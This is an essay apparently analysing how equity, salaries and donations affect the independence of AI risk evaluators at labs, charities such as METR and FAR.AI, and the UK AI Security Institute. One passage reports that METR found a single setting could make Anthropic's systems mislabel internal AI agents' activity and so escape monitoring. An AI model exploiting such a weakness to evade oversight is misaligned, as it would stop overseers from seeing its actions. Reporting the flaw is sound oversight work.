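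Disclosure is easy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. They exaggerated more when the other person knew about this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An evaluator who has disclosed a large shareholding might also feel freer to defend the company, though writing publicly about policy is very different from advising someone on the value of coins.

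### What financial auditors may own

Financial auditing already has strict rules for this problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses them as a model for outside reviews of AI labs. It recommends that individual auditors hold no direct financial stake in a company they assess and that their pay not depend on the result. It notes that such independence rules are standard under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. US rules also generally cover an auditor's spouse, so a financial auditor in Karnofsky's position could not have audited Anthropic.

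Scholl's proposal would not make a lab's own evaluators independent by the standard of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which treats companies' internal audit departments as insufficiently independent by themselves, even when they operate separately from product teams. An employee paid in cash still depends on the lab for promotion and continued work. The comparison with auditing does give the proposal limited support, because auditing rules treat share ownership as a conflict of interest without requiring proof that a particular auditor is biased.

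The ban would be hard to apply strictly to AI because many people qualified to assess frontier models used to work at the labs and still own shares, and shares in an unlisted lab can be hard to sell quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests a compromise in which lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under review, while other participants may hold it if they disclose it. Labs could adapt this for their own staff by replacing equity with cash only for the few people who sign the final risk assessment. That would be cheaper and easier than paying every evaluator in cash, but colleagues with stock would still choose and interpret much of the evidence.

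An outside evaluator without shares in a lab can still lose a lot of income if the lab stops hiring it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessment organisations are small enough to become dependent on the AI companies they assess. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI evaluator with four clients that paid equally would get 25% of its fees from each, and there are few frontier labs to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues want a separate fund to pay evaluators, so that a lab does not directly pay the people who judge it.

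Evaluators may also hope to work for the lab one day. Someone at a charity who could move to OpenAI and receive $1.5 million of stock a year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Financial regulators limit such moves with cooling-off periods. In the United States, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client, and some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI would protect independence, but it might discourage people from becoming evaluators.

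### Whether any lab has adopted the rule

No frontier lab is publicly known to pay its internal risk evaluators only in cash. Google DeepMind still offered equity in its August 2026 advert for safety engineers, and Anthropic offered it to Carlsmith. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* thought the proposal was useful partly because it looked easy to carry out, so a lab's decision to adopt or ignore it would reveal something about its priorities. Cost is not a convincing reason to reject the proposal for a small team, but a lab might reasonably worry about losing recruits or setting its evaluators apart from their colleagues.

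Labs have instead begun to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. In a pilot at Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's systems mislabel the activity of its internal AI agents, so that anyone would be much less likely to monitor them. METR said the flaw was very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

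Outside reviews are also cheap by the labs' standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the most thorough kinds would cost several million dollars a year. But labs still control much of the evaluators' access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers could have exit clauses that let them withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. A lab could use such a clause to suppress the most damaging results, no matter how independent the evaluators were.

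Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be "financially independent" of the companies. This independence requirement does not cover a lab's own evaluators, who will often see a problem first and decide whether to raise it.

A lab could cheaply test whether equity affects its evaluators' judgment by giving the same anonymised test results to employees with similar experience but very different amounts of stock, and asking each privately how dangerous the model was. If those with more stock consistently rated it safer, the lab would have good reason to pay its evaluators in cash. Early employees, who tend to have more stock, may differ from later ones in other ways, so it would be better to assign new evaluators to cash or stock at random, if enough of them agreed.

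## Safety organisations that recruit without equity

Charities and government institutes already pay their risk evaluators entirely in cash, because they have no shares to give. Their staff have no personal stake in a lab's share price unless they still hold one from an earlier job. But these organisations have to compete for staff with companies that offer both cash and stock.

### What they pay

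Pay varies widely among the independent organisations. METR, the Berkeley charity that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, pays the most of those in the table below. Its figures come from the June 2026 job listings of METR (2026) and from its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, an August advert for people to investigate security incidents inside labs. FAR.AI, another Berkeley research charity, offers less in its adverts *Research Scientist*, *Senior Research Engineer* and *Research Lead*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that now works mainly on AI policy and public communication, also offers less than METR in its advert *Technical Governance Researcher*. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 advert for researchers who attack AI systems to find weaknesses.

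| Employer and job | Advertised cash pay per year | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 | none |
| METR, incident investigator | $402,000–$579,000 | none |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $120,000–$190,000 | none |
| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | none |
| FAR.AI, research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | none |
| MIRI, technical governance researcher | $120,000–$200,000 | none |
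| UK AI Security Institute, red team researcher | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | none |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety engineer in the US | $200,000–$291,000, including target bonus | Alphabet stock, amount not stated |
| Anthropic, staff software engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | Anthropic stock, amount not stated |

The Anthropic job is for a senior software engineer, so it is only a rough guide to what the company pays safety researchers. Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* gives no pay range. Redwood is a Berkeley group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm.

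METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and the job adverts support this claim. Its lowest technical salary is almost as much as the highest cash pay in Google's advert. For METR, at least, the pay gap with the labs is almost entirely due to stock.

How much that matters depends on when someone chooses between a charity and a lab. In the opening worked example, the lab's package was worth $400,000 a year at first, and the midpoint of METR's range for technical staff, about $394,000, would nearly match it. After the share price rose fivefold, moving to METR would have cost the researcher about $1 million a year. A well-funded charity should therefore find it easier to hire people before they join a lab than to hire them away afterwards. Hiring them before they join is still difficult when the lab's initial grants are as large as OpenAI's.

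METR has raised its pay quickly. It offered $158,000 to $276,000 around 2023, and $257,795 to $450,885 for senior researchers by November 2025. The 2026 range is about 11% higher than the November 2025 range and about 80% higher than the 2023 one, though the jobs are not identical. An older METR listing describes pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity", which is a lower standard than matching the top AI labs.

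### What they offer instead

In *Head of Engineering (Research)*, FAR.AI warns that people who want "an equity upside", or who value pay above everything else, would fit the job poorly. *Research Lead* gives a similar warning to anyone who can work only with the largest computing clusters. FAR.AI is deliberately using the sorting effect to let people who care most about money rule themselves out before an interview.

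In return, a research lead can choose a research agenda, build a team to pursue it, and direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers working on related problems. One track is open to senior people whose ideas fall outside FAR.AI's existing programmes. This freedom may appeal to lab researchers who are tired of building products.

Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK institute in December 2023, expecting to give up most of his technical safety research and advise on policy instead. He had assumed that such research fitted better inside a company with powerful models. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls that assumption "a bad take". He now thinks that labs pursue a fairly narrow set of safety strategies, partly because they concentrate on work that only they can do, and partly because of their culture and some groupthink. Independent groups might find the strategies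 that work. Irving has an interest in this argument because he is about to start such a group, but he is also admitting that he was wrong.

Independent organisations also give researchers more freedom to speak, though not complete freedom. FAR.AI says it does not censor its researchers, and asks only that they protect confidential information and make clear when they are speaking for themselves. Its researchers have no shares in FAR.AI to lose by criticising it or anyone else. But FAR.AI tests unreleased models for OpenAI, and confidentiality could cover some of the most important things its researchers learn from that work. The UK institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies.

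Some of these jobs are short-term. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) describes an eight-week fellowship that MIRI's governance team planned for early 2026, which paid $1,200 a week, or $9,600 in all. Redwood Research directs people who want a fellowship to two outside programmes, MATS and Astra. Staff at the UK institute describe their time there as a "tour of duty" in government.

A short stint suits a new graduate, or a lab employee who has already sold their stock. It is much less suitable for someone halfway through a four-year vesting schedule, because they forfeit the same unvested shares whether they leave for two years or for good. A lab could solve this by pausing the schedule while an employee works in government, but the employee would then be assessing AI companies while expecting stock from one of them.

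Influence may be the strongest attraction for people who want to affect what labs do. METR's job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* mentions its early safety tests with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022 and its "time horizon" measure, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete and which METR says governments use to inform national policy. Adverts present such work favourably, but Anthropic did let METR's staff inside the company, where they found the serious monitoring flaw described in the last section.

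### What they lack besides equity

Irving agrees that some research is easiest inside a lab. His examples are full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and work that needs complete access to the internals of the most capable models. FAR.AI manages its own computing cluster, but it warns applicants that it can't match the largest ones.

Access to models depends on the companies that own them. METR uses free model access and "tokens", the units companies use to meter model use. The UK institute gets several frontier models before release, but its researchers do not learn how the companies trained them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). METR has begun to place staff inside labs for up to several weeks at a time, with deeper access. A lab that dislikes the results can decline to repeat the placement,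 but would find it harder to stop its own staff from seeing its models.

Safety organisations are also short of money. METR has to assess increasingly complicated arguments that labs make about the safety of their models, so it needs people who might otherwise work at those labs. In a fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that finding excellent researchers and engineers was the main limit on METR's work, and that fundraising partly limited recruitment, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering." Barnes was asking for donations, so she had good reason to stress the problem. She gave no figure for how many candidates had turned METR down for a lab.

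METR's website lists 27 technical staff, not counting its leaders. If they earned the midpoint of the advertised range, their salaries would total about $10.6 million a year. Paying each of them $850,000, in line with the last section's estimate for mid-level lab researchers, would more than double that to about $23 million. They would still earn far less than the labs' star researchers.

Safety organisations can also lose candidates by hiring slowly. FAR.AI's process for research leads takes four to six weeks and about 50 hours of the candidate's time, mostly in a paid five-day trial. The UK's Civil Service Commission, which regulates government recruitment, found that specialists in frontier AI normally expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. A small charity has good reason to be careful, since one poor hire affects a large part of its work, but a candidate who already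 has an offer from a lab may not wait.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Security Institute in November 2023. It is part of the government's science and technology department and tests whether AI systems could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, among other dangers. The New York Times reported that it had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. The institute has claimed more than 100 technical staff alone, so the newspaper's count may have left some people out.

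The AI Security Institute pays above normal civil service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to each researcher's base salary. The allowance is part of ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to the institute's *Careers* page.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
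| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. The institute says the allowance and its exemption from the usual pay framework for government technology jobs are justified because the work requires expertise in frontier AI. It also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 at the top level and brings the package to roughly £167,000.

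The AI Security Institute's pay is generous by the standards of British public research. In August 2026 The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national institute for data science and AI, offered between £45,505 and £51,241 for a research engineer in defence and national security. The AI Security Institute's lowest total is more than a quarter above the top of that range.

The institute can't match even the cash part of an OpenAI package. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent an average of £2.3 million per employee in 2025, about 16 times the institute's top salary. Excluding share awards, the average was about £800,000, though this includes taxes and other costs on top of wages.

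Maximum pay also appears not to have changed for at least a year. A 2025 advert for a Research Scientist at the institute had the same £145,000 maximum, with a base salary of £68,770. The institute has since raised the base by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. Someone on the maximum now gets about £1,700 more in pension contributions but no rise in pay.

Lack of money probably doesn't explain this. Doubling the pay of 100 people who earn £145,000 each would cost another £14.5 million a year, about 4% of the institute's £360 million in funding. That funding also has to cover computing and the institute's other work, presumably over several years. The harder problem for a government is to justify paying a 25-year-old researcher far more than the senior officials who take the decisions.

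#### How it hires

Officials must normally fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute used an exception, which the law allows when the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 the institute's department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.

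The commission then introduced new "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without an open competition as long as the jobs and interviews met agreed conditions. As the institute reported back and kept to the conditions, the commission allowed it more exceptions. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said the arrangement helped it compete for people in demand around the world. The commission has since extended the approach to other organisations.

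Security vetting may still exclude some candidates who come from American labs. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but it strongly prefers those who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. Eligibility usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

#### Whom it has hired and lost

Leung had led OpenAI's governance team and left in 2023 to join the institute, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. She now also advises the prime minister on AI. Irving came from DeepMind and became chief scientist. The red team that wrote the September advert works with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Xander Davies, who helps lead the team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a job at a technology company in San Francisco.

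The New York Times reported that many staff had walked away from multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. It did not say how many, or whether they had given up existing stock or declined new offers. Turning down a $2 million offer and forfeiting $2 million of unvested shares are the same loss on paper, but people usually find it harder to give up what they think of as their own.

Irving's departure in 2026 is the best-documented loss, and he didn't go to a lab. He moved back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and is starting an alignment nonprofit, while continuing to advise the institute. The institute's careers page also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. Much less is public about the ordinary researchers who have left, whom a lab could most easily tempt with a higher salary.

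The institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, comes from government and business. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he took the job in August, and that he had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute. The institute's careers page listed no open technical jobs in November 2026, so a shortage of applicants was not limiting its growth then. It may have been between hiring rounds, or have filled the posts it had money for.

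#### Authority without regulatory power

When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing. It published results within six days of the announcement. Irving recalls that soon after he arrived, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety pledges by AI companies, which is a chance few researchers at a charity would get.

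However, the institute can't order a company to change or withhold a model. It finds weaknesses and reports them, and the company decides what to do. A researcher who wants to stop a dangerous release might have more influence as a senior employee of the company, if they were willing to use it.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. After joining the institute, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. The size of his stake isn't public, but, ignoring dilution, each $10,000 of stock at the earlier valuation would have become about $3.75 million. Hogarth told The New York Times that the choice was "expensive" but right, and that he had a mortgage when he made it.

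His decision went further than the labs require of their own evaluators, who can normally keep their shares. But a government can't rely on everyone doing the same. Requiring recruits to sell as soon as they join would deter many former lab employees if they expected the shares to keep rising, and those are often the people who understand the models best.

### Should charities pay more?

MIRI advertises a "comfortable living wage" meant to let staff feel fairly treated and concentrate on their work, while METR tries to match the labs' base salaries. Part of the difference comes from the jobs. MIRI's governance researchers mostly read, write and attend meetings, while METR needs engineers whom the labs also want. But charities and their donors also disagree about how much a person should have to give up to work on safety.

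Supporters of higher pay argue that not every talented person will work on safety out of goodness. Many ambitious people in San Francisco work 70 hours a week to get ahead in AI, and some of them might work just as hard on alignment if it brought money and status. On this view, if a researcher makes an important discovery, their motives don't matter much.

This argument is strongest where others can check the result. If someone finds a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, the method works whether they took the job to reduce risk or to earn money. The argument is weaker for risk evaluation, where the evidence is often ambiguous and an employer has to trust the evaluator's judgement. A charity could reasonably offer engineers high salaries and still closely examine the motives of the people who write its risk reports.

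Critics ask whether one recruit motivated by money at $200,000 would achieve more than two committed ones at $100,000 each. That depends on whether the charity can find a second committed person who is good enough. Barnes called the shortage of excellent researchers METR's main constraint, and very few applicants to DeepMind's safety team reach the final interviews. If a charity has already hired every good enough candidate who will accept $100,000, it can't use the money it saves by keeping salaries low to hire another researcher at that salary.

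The critics could make a stronger point about cost. Suppose a charity employs 20 researchers at $150,000 and doubles everyone's pay to attract five more. Its payroll rises from $3 million to $7.5 million, so each extra researcher costs $900,000, which is more than a mid-level researcher's total compensation at a lab. The cost per extra researcher is lower if higher pay also keeps people. If five of the original 20 would otherwise have left and not been replaced, the charity has ten more researchers than it would have had, at $525,000 each.

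A charity can reduce the cost by paying more only to the people it would otherwise lose. METR and FAR.AI say they may exceed their advertised ranges for exceptional candidates. But colleagues who do similar work for less may resent it, and Anthropic refused to bid for individual employees partly for that reason.

High pay could also change the organisation. People who came for the money may leave when a lab offers more. A charity with a large payroll might also seek commercial income, because it is steadier than grants from a few donors. OpenAI went from charity to company within a few years, though probably more to pay for computing than for staff.

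Low pay is an imperfect test of commitment. A dedicated researcher with children and student debt may have to refuse $120,000 in Berkeley, one of the most expensive parts of the United States, while someone who made $10 million at Anthropic can accept it with only a mild interest in the work. As more lab employees become rich, charities that pay low salaries could fill with people who made their money at the labs. Some of them would be excellent researchers, but they might still own shares in the companies they assess.

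FAR.AI takes a middle position, aiming to pay competitively but not to satisfy people for whom pay matters most. This seems sensible for a charity that has trouble hiring able people who want to do the work but can't afford to. Competitive pay would waste donations if candidates were turning the charity down mainly because it lacks computing power or access to models, since a higher salary wouldn't fix either.

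### Donations from lab employees

Donations from the labs' own staff could fund higher salaries. Weinberg described Anthropic's charity costs as an early sign of the very large sums about to reach nonprofits. Anthropic's employees have pledged roughly $20 billion of stock. If 1% of that went to independent safety research, the $200 million would pay about 500 people for a year at the midpoint of METR's salary range, or nearly 1,300 at the midpoint of FAR.AI's range for research scientists.

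No one knows how much will go to AI safety. Many donors come from effective altruism, which also supports causes such as global health and animal welfare, and the lock-up will delay most of the gifts.

METR's donation page, *Why donate?*, says the organisation "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." Its earlier policy, described in Barnes's fundraising post, allowed gifts from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as lab employees together provided less than half of METR's funding.

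The old limit was far above the 10% or 15% of fees at which other professions start to worry about a single client. The comparison isn't exact, because employees give as individuals and many want their employer to face tough critics. But their gifts depend on the same share price.

Suppose a charity with a $10 million budget gets $4 million a year in Anthropic stock from donors who each give a fixed number of shares. If one of its reports cut the share price by 10%, the charity would lose $400,000, or about the cost of one METR researcher. Selling donated shares immediately would protect it from later price falls, but the following year's gifts would still be worth less. Donors who disliked the report could also stop giving.

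METR's current rule removes most of this pressure, but it also turns away some of the people most likely to support METR's work. Some pressure may remain. The statement on the donation page does not mention former employees, who may still own a lot of stock. According to its website, METR also receives money from pooled funds, whose managers collect donations from many people and choose where to send them. A lab employee's gift to such a fund might reach METR without the donor directing it there. The donor would then have much less influence, but METR's income would still depend slightly on the wealth of lab staff.

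METR has never accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. Because its funding comes from several sources, METR can lose one supporter without losing most of its budget. It promises to disclose any remaining conflicts of interest in its assessments of companies.

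The free tokens are a harder problem because they come from the companies METR assesses and are worth a lot to an organisation that runs models on thousands of tasks. If METR refused them, it would have to spend donations on buying access from the same companies, and some of the models it needs are not for sale. METR therefore accepts the tokens and discloses this.

Some critics think METR was never fully independent. One complaint is about a grant of about $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly recommended in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, is married to Anthropic's president. Another critic said METR was not independent but could not name an organisation better placed to do its work.

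Others think charities can be too strict about which donations they accept. When someone asked whether METR should take the money Google adds to its employees' donations, one reply was that refusing it on principle would be a mistake, because the money probably gave Google no legal power over the charity. But a donor can influence a charity without legal power, because the charity knows the donor might give again.

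Organisations like METR have the strongest reason to refuse donations from lab employees, because they mainly judge particular labs. A charity that trains students or develops methods anyone can use has less reason to refuse, because it rarely has to say whether one company's model is safe. It could accept the donations, publish the total, and cap the share that comes from any one company's staff. If enough charities did this, foundations that now support the whole field could give more to the evaluators that have to refuse lab employees' money.

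## What data on researchers' careers show

Universities have been losing AI researchers to companies for longer than safety charities have, and economists have much better data on universities. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019.

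The study does not identify safety researchers, who are a much smaller group. Information about their careers comes from surveys of training programmes, rough headcounts and individual accounts.

### The Census study

The economists matched researchers in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of academic publications, to confidential US Census Bureau records of their employers and quarterly earnings. They classed someone as an AI researcher if the field they published in most was AI or a closely related one, such as computer vision or data science.

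This let them follow people who had stopped publishing, which earlier studies based only on papers could not do. But they could match only 63% of author-and-paper pairs. The data also leave out anyone who never published a paper, including many engineers at labs and the safety researchers who share their work only on forums such as LessWrong.

"Industry" is also broader than it sounds. It covers every employer except universities, colleges and a few similar schools, so a researcher at MIRI, a charity, would have counted as working in industry.

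Pay at the top of industry more than tripled over the period. The table shows the earnings, in 2015 dollars, that only the best-paid 1% exceeded.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

The gap between industry and university pay was much smaller for most researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 at universities, while women averaged $113,000 in industry and $77,000 at universities. The university averages include some doctoral students and part-time teachers, so the gap for an established professor may have been different.

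The earnings include vested stock and exercised options, but not unexercised options or later gains on shares. The study therefore understates what equity was worth, and can't separate the effect of a dollar of stock from that of a dollar of salary. The data also end before OpenAI and Anthropic made many of their staff rich.

From 2017, the share of academics under 40 who left each year for large, established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who left for all other employers stayed at about 2.6%. Start-up stock has the most room to grow, so if young researchers had mainly wanted gains from equity, moves to start-ups should have risen too. The comparison is rough because established firms had to be at least 20 years old. Google reached that age in 2018, so some of the increase may come from Google moving into the category.

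Researchers can also earn money from a company without leaving their university. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the true figures are probably higher because the records miss most consulting income. A professor who advises a lab may have a conflict of interest much like an employee's but still counts as an academic in the study.

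### What happens after a move

People who change jobs usually get a raise wherever they go. To allow for this, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Those who went to industry earned 63% more than those who changed universities. For scientists in general, the difference was 23%.

Suppose two academics each earn $100,000. One moves to another university and earns $110,000. On these figures, the other would earn about $179,000 by moving to industry.

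The people who moved to industry also wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents. If safety researchers follow the same pattern, a move to a lab could keep useful methods and test results from everyone else. The pattern might be weaker for them, since labs have reasons to publish safety work that don't apply to trade secrets. Some of the people who moved may have wanted to write fewer papers.

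None of this shows that pay caused the moves. The Census records contain the salary each person accepted but not the offers they refused, and a researcher who went to Google purely for its computers would still have got a raise. If 100 academics moved to industry, their earnings would look the same whether 80 of them needed the extra money to persuade them or only 20 did.

Comparing movers with other movers removes some differences between people, but those who choose industry may still care more about money or have received unusually good offers. The timing is also inconclusive, because industry jobs became better paid and more useful for research in the same years. Top pay in industry began to climb in the early 2010s, when researchers showed how much neural networks could do with more data and computing power, most of which companies owned.

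*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tried to distinguish between these causes using 786,118 AI papers. It focused on researchers whose careers could be followed for at least five years, about 10% of whom moved from academia to industry. Those who worked on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, were more likely to move, and so were those whose work was more influential.

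Deep learning needs a lot of computing power, which supports the idea that people moved to get it. But companies were also bidding hardest for deep learning experts. The study acknowledges that without salary data, it is hard to tell whether people moved for money or computing power.

### What Stern's job offers reveal

The economist Scott Stern found a better way to measure the pay scientists give up for their research. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he collected job offers made to postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several, and compared the offers each person received. Jobs with more room for science, such as freedom to publish, paid less, even when he looked only at jobs outside universities.

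The result depended on comparing offers to the same person. The following invented example shows why.

| | Offer with freedom to publish | Offer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger researcher | $110,000 | $130,000 |
| Weaker researcher | $80,000 | $100,000 |

Suppose each researcher is offered $20,000 less for the job with freedom than for the job without it. The stronger researcher takes the job with freedom, and the weaker one takes the job without it. If we compared only the jobs they accepted, the one with freedom would pay $10,000 more. The stronger researcher gets better offers of every kind, which hides the cost of freedom.

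Their choices also show that the stronger researcher values freedom at $20,000 a year at least, and the weaker one values it at less. An average price can therefore hide large differences between people, and a charity needs to find only the few who value what it offers.

The method could work for safety researchers, but a lab and a charity differ in too many ways for one comparison to show how much pay someone would give up for research freedom alone. A researcher might have an $850,000 offer from a lab, in line with the estimate for mid-level researchers, and a $394,000 offer from METR. Accepting METR's offer would show that its advantages, taken together, were worth at least $456,000 a year to that person. Those advantages might include freedom to criticise labs, influence on policy and having no stake in a lab's success, minus the drawback of having less computing power. The size of the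 pay gap is also debatable, because more than half of the lab's offer may be stock and people disagree about what it will be worth.

Comparing two offers from labs with different publishing rules would be a cleaner test. Some people negotiate these rules individually. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that the company would have to approve what he published about his work there. He could write freely about anything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If labs let recruits trade some of their stock for terms like these, we could see how much stock they would give up.

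A promise of freedom is worth less if the employer might not keep it. Jurowetzki and colleagues report that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the limits and risks of large language models. A safety researcher who expects this kind of dispute may reasonably accept lower pay to avoid it.

Some evidence suggests that able technical people outside biology also accept lower pay. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes research in which high-ability graduates at start-ups earned roughly 20% less than similar graduates at established firms. The start-up graduates highly valued autonomy and the chance to work with new technology. A safety charity can offer autonomy, but it is less able to offer work with the newest models, which belong to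 the labs.

### Where people go after safety training

Many people enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to do a few months of research with an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the largest, takes about 120 fellows at a time. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, or roughly 18 for each place. Plenty of people want to enter the field, but experienced researchers are scarce.

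*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. The author produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and called it "more directional than a conclusion". Some of the people profiled were still on a fellowship, which would raise the percentage if the author counted them.

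When a reader asked how many had gone to frontier labs, the author estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked there outside the safety teams. On these figures, few fellows use safety training as a route to a better-paid job building models. But the 80% includes people on the labs' own safety teams. A fellow who chose Anthropic over a charity for its stock would count as a success, so the figure is weak evidence about the sorting effect.

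MATS surveyed alumni about their careers in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that those who replied were probably more engaged and successful than those who didn't. The results also place between 50% and 100% of each group in a "frontier lab" column. MATS doesn't define the term, and the numbers are too high to be believable, especially since most of the same people also appear under safety organisations.

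The survey is more useful on how the programme helped. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). All of these would help someone get a job at either a lab or a charity, so they don't explain why a person chose one over the other. We would learn much more from a survey that asked alumni to list every offer they had received.

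### How many safety researchers there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related policy, research and campaigning. Its author counted staff using team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. The table shows some of the technical estimates.

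| Organisation | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |
| FAR.AI | 15 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 10 |
| Meta | 5 |

The four labs together have 90 people, or about 15% of the total. Readers of the post thought the lab figures were too low, and one estimated that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. The author agreed that the method could miss many people who work on safety only some of the time. The UK institute's figure also looks low, since it has claimed more than 100 technical staff.

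A later estimate for the labs is much higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) compared safety staff with the total workforce at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the result as roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three.

OpenAI has 15 safety researchers in one count and about 200 in the other, a difference that hiring can't explain. The smaller count probably covers people who study the long-term dangers of very capable systems, while the larger one probably also includes people who stop current products from giving harmful answers. Both are safety work, but someone who filters abuse from a chatbot might not have worked at METR otherwise.

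The labs' share of the field depends greatly on which count is used. The 2025 estimate puts about 514 technical researchers outside the four labs. If the labs employ 90, their share is 15%, but if they employ about 378 (Olson's total plus five at Meta), it is 42%.

The 2025 analysis also estimated that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year. That is probably too low, because it assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. The author's totals of 300 for 2022 and 600 for 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year, though some of that comes from finding organisations that the earlier count had missed.

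### Who stays

No lab publishes a retention rate for its safety researchers. The closest figure is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI lost nearly half of its long-term safety staff in 2024. He told Fortune that about 16 of roughly 30 people remained by August. The 2025 analysis has a similar figure of 15 for OpenAI, which suggests that both used a similar, narrow definition of safety staff.

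OpenAI's equity was rising steeply in value at the time, so these people left despite a large financial reason to stay. We can't tell how many would have left without that reason, or whether those who stayed had more unvested stock.

News reports of resignations are a poor guide to how often researchers leave. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit that year and argued in The Atlantic that labs should run like nuclear plants. If the team had about 200 people, his departure was 0.5% of it. Another twenty people could have left that year without press coverage, or nobody else might have left.

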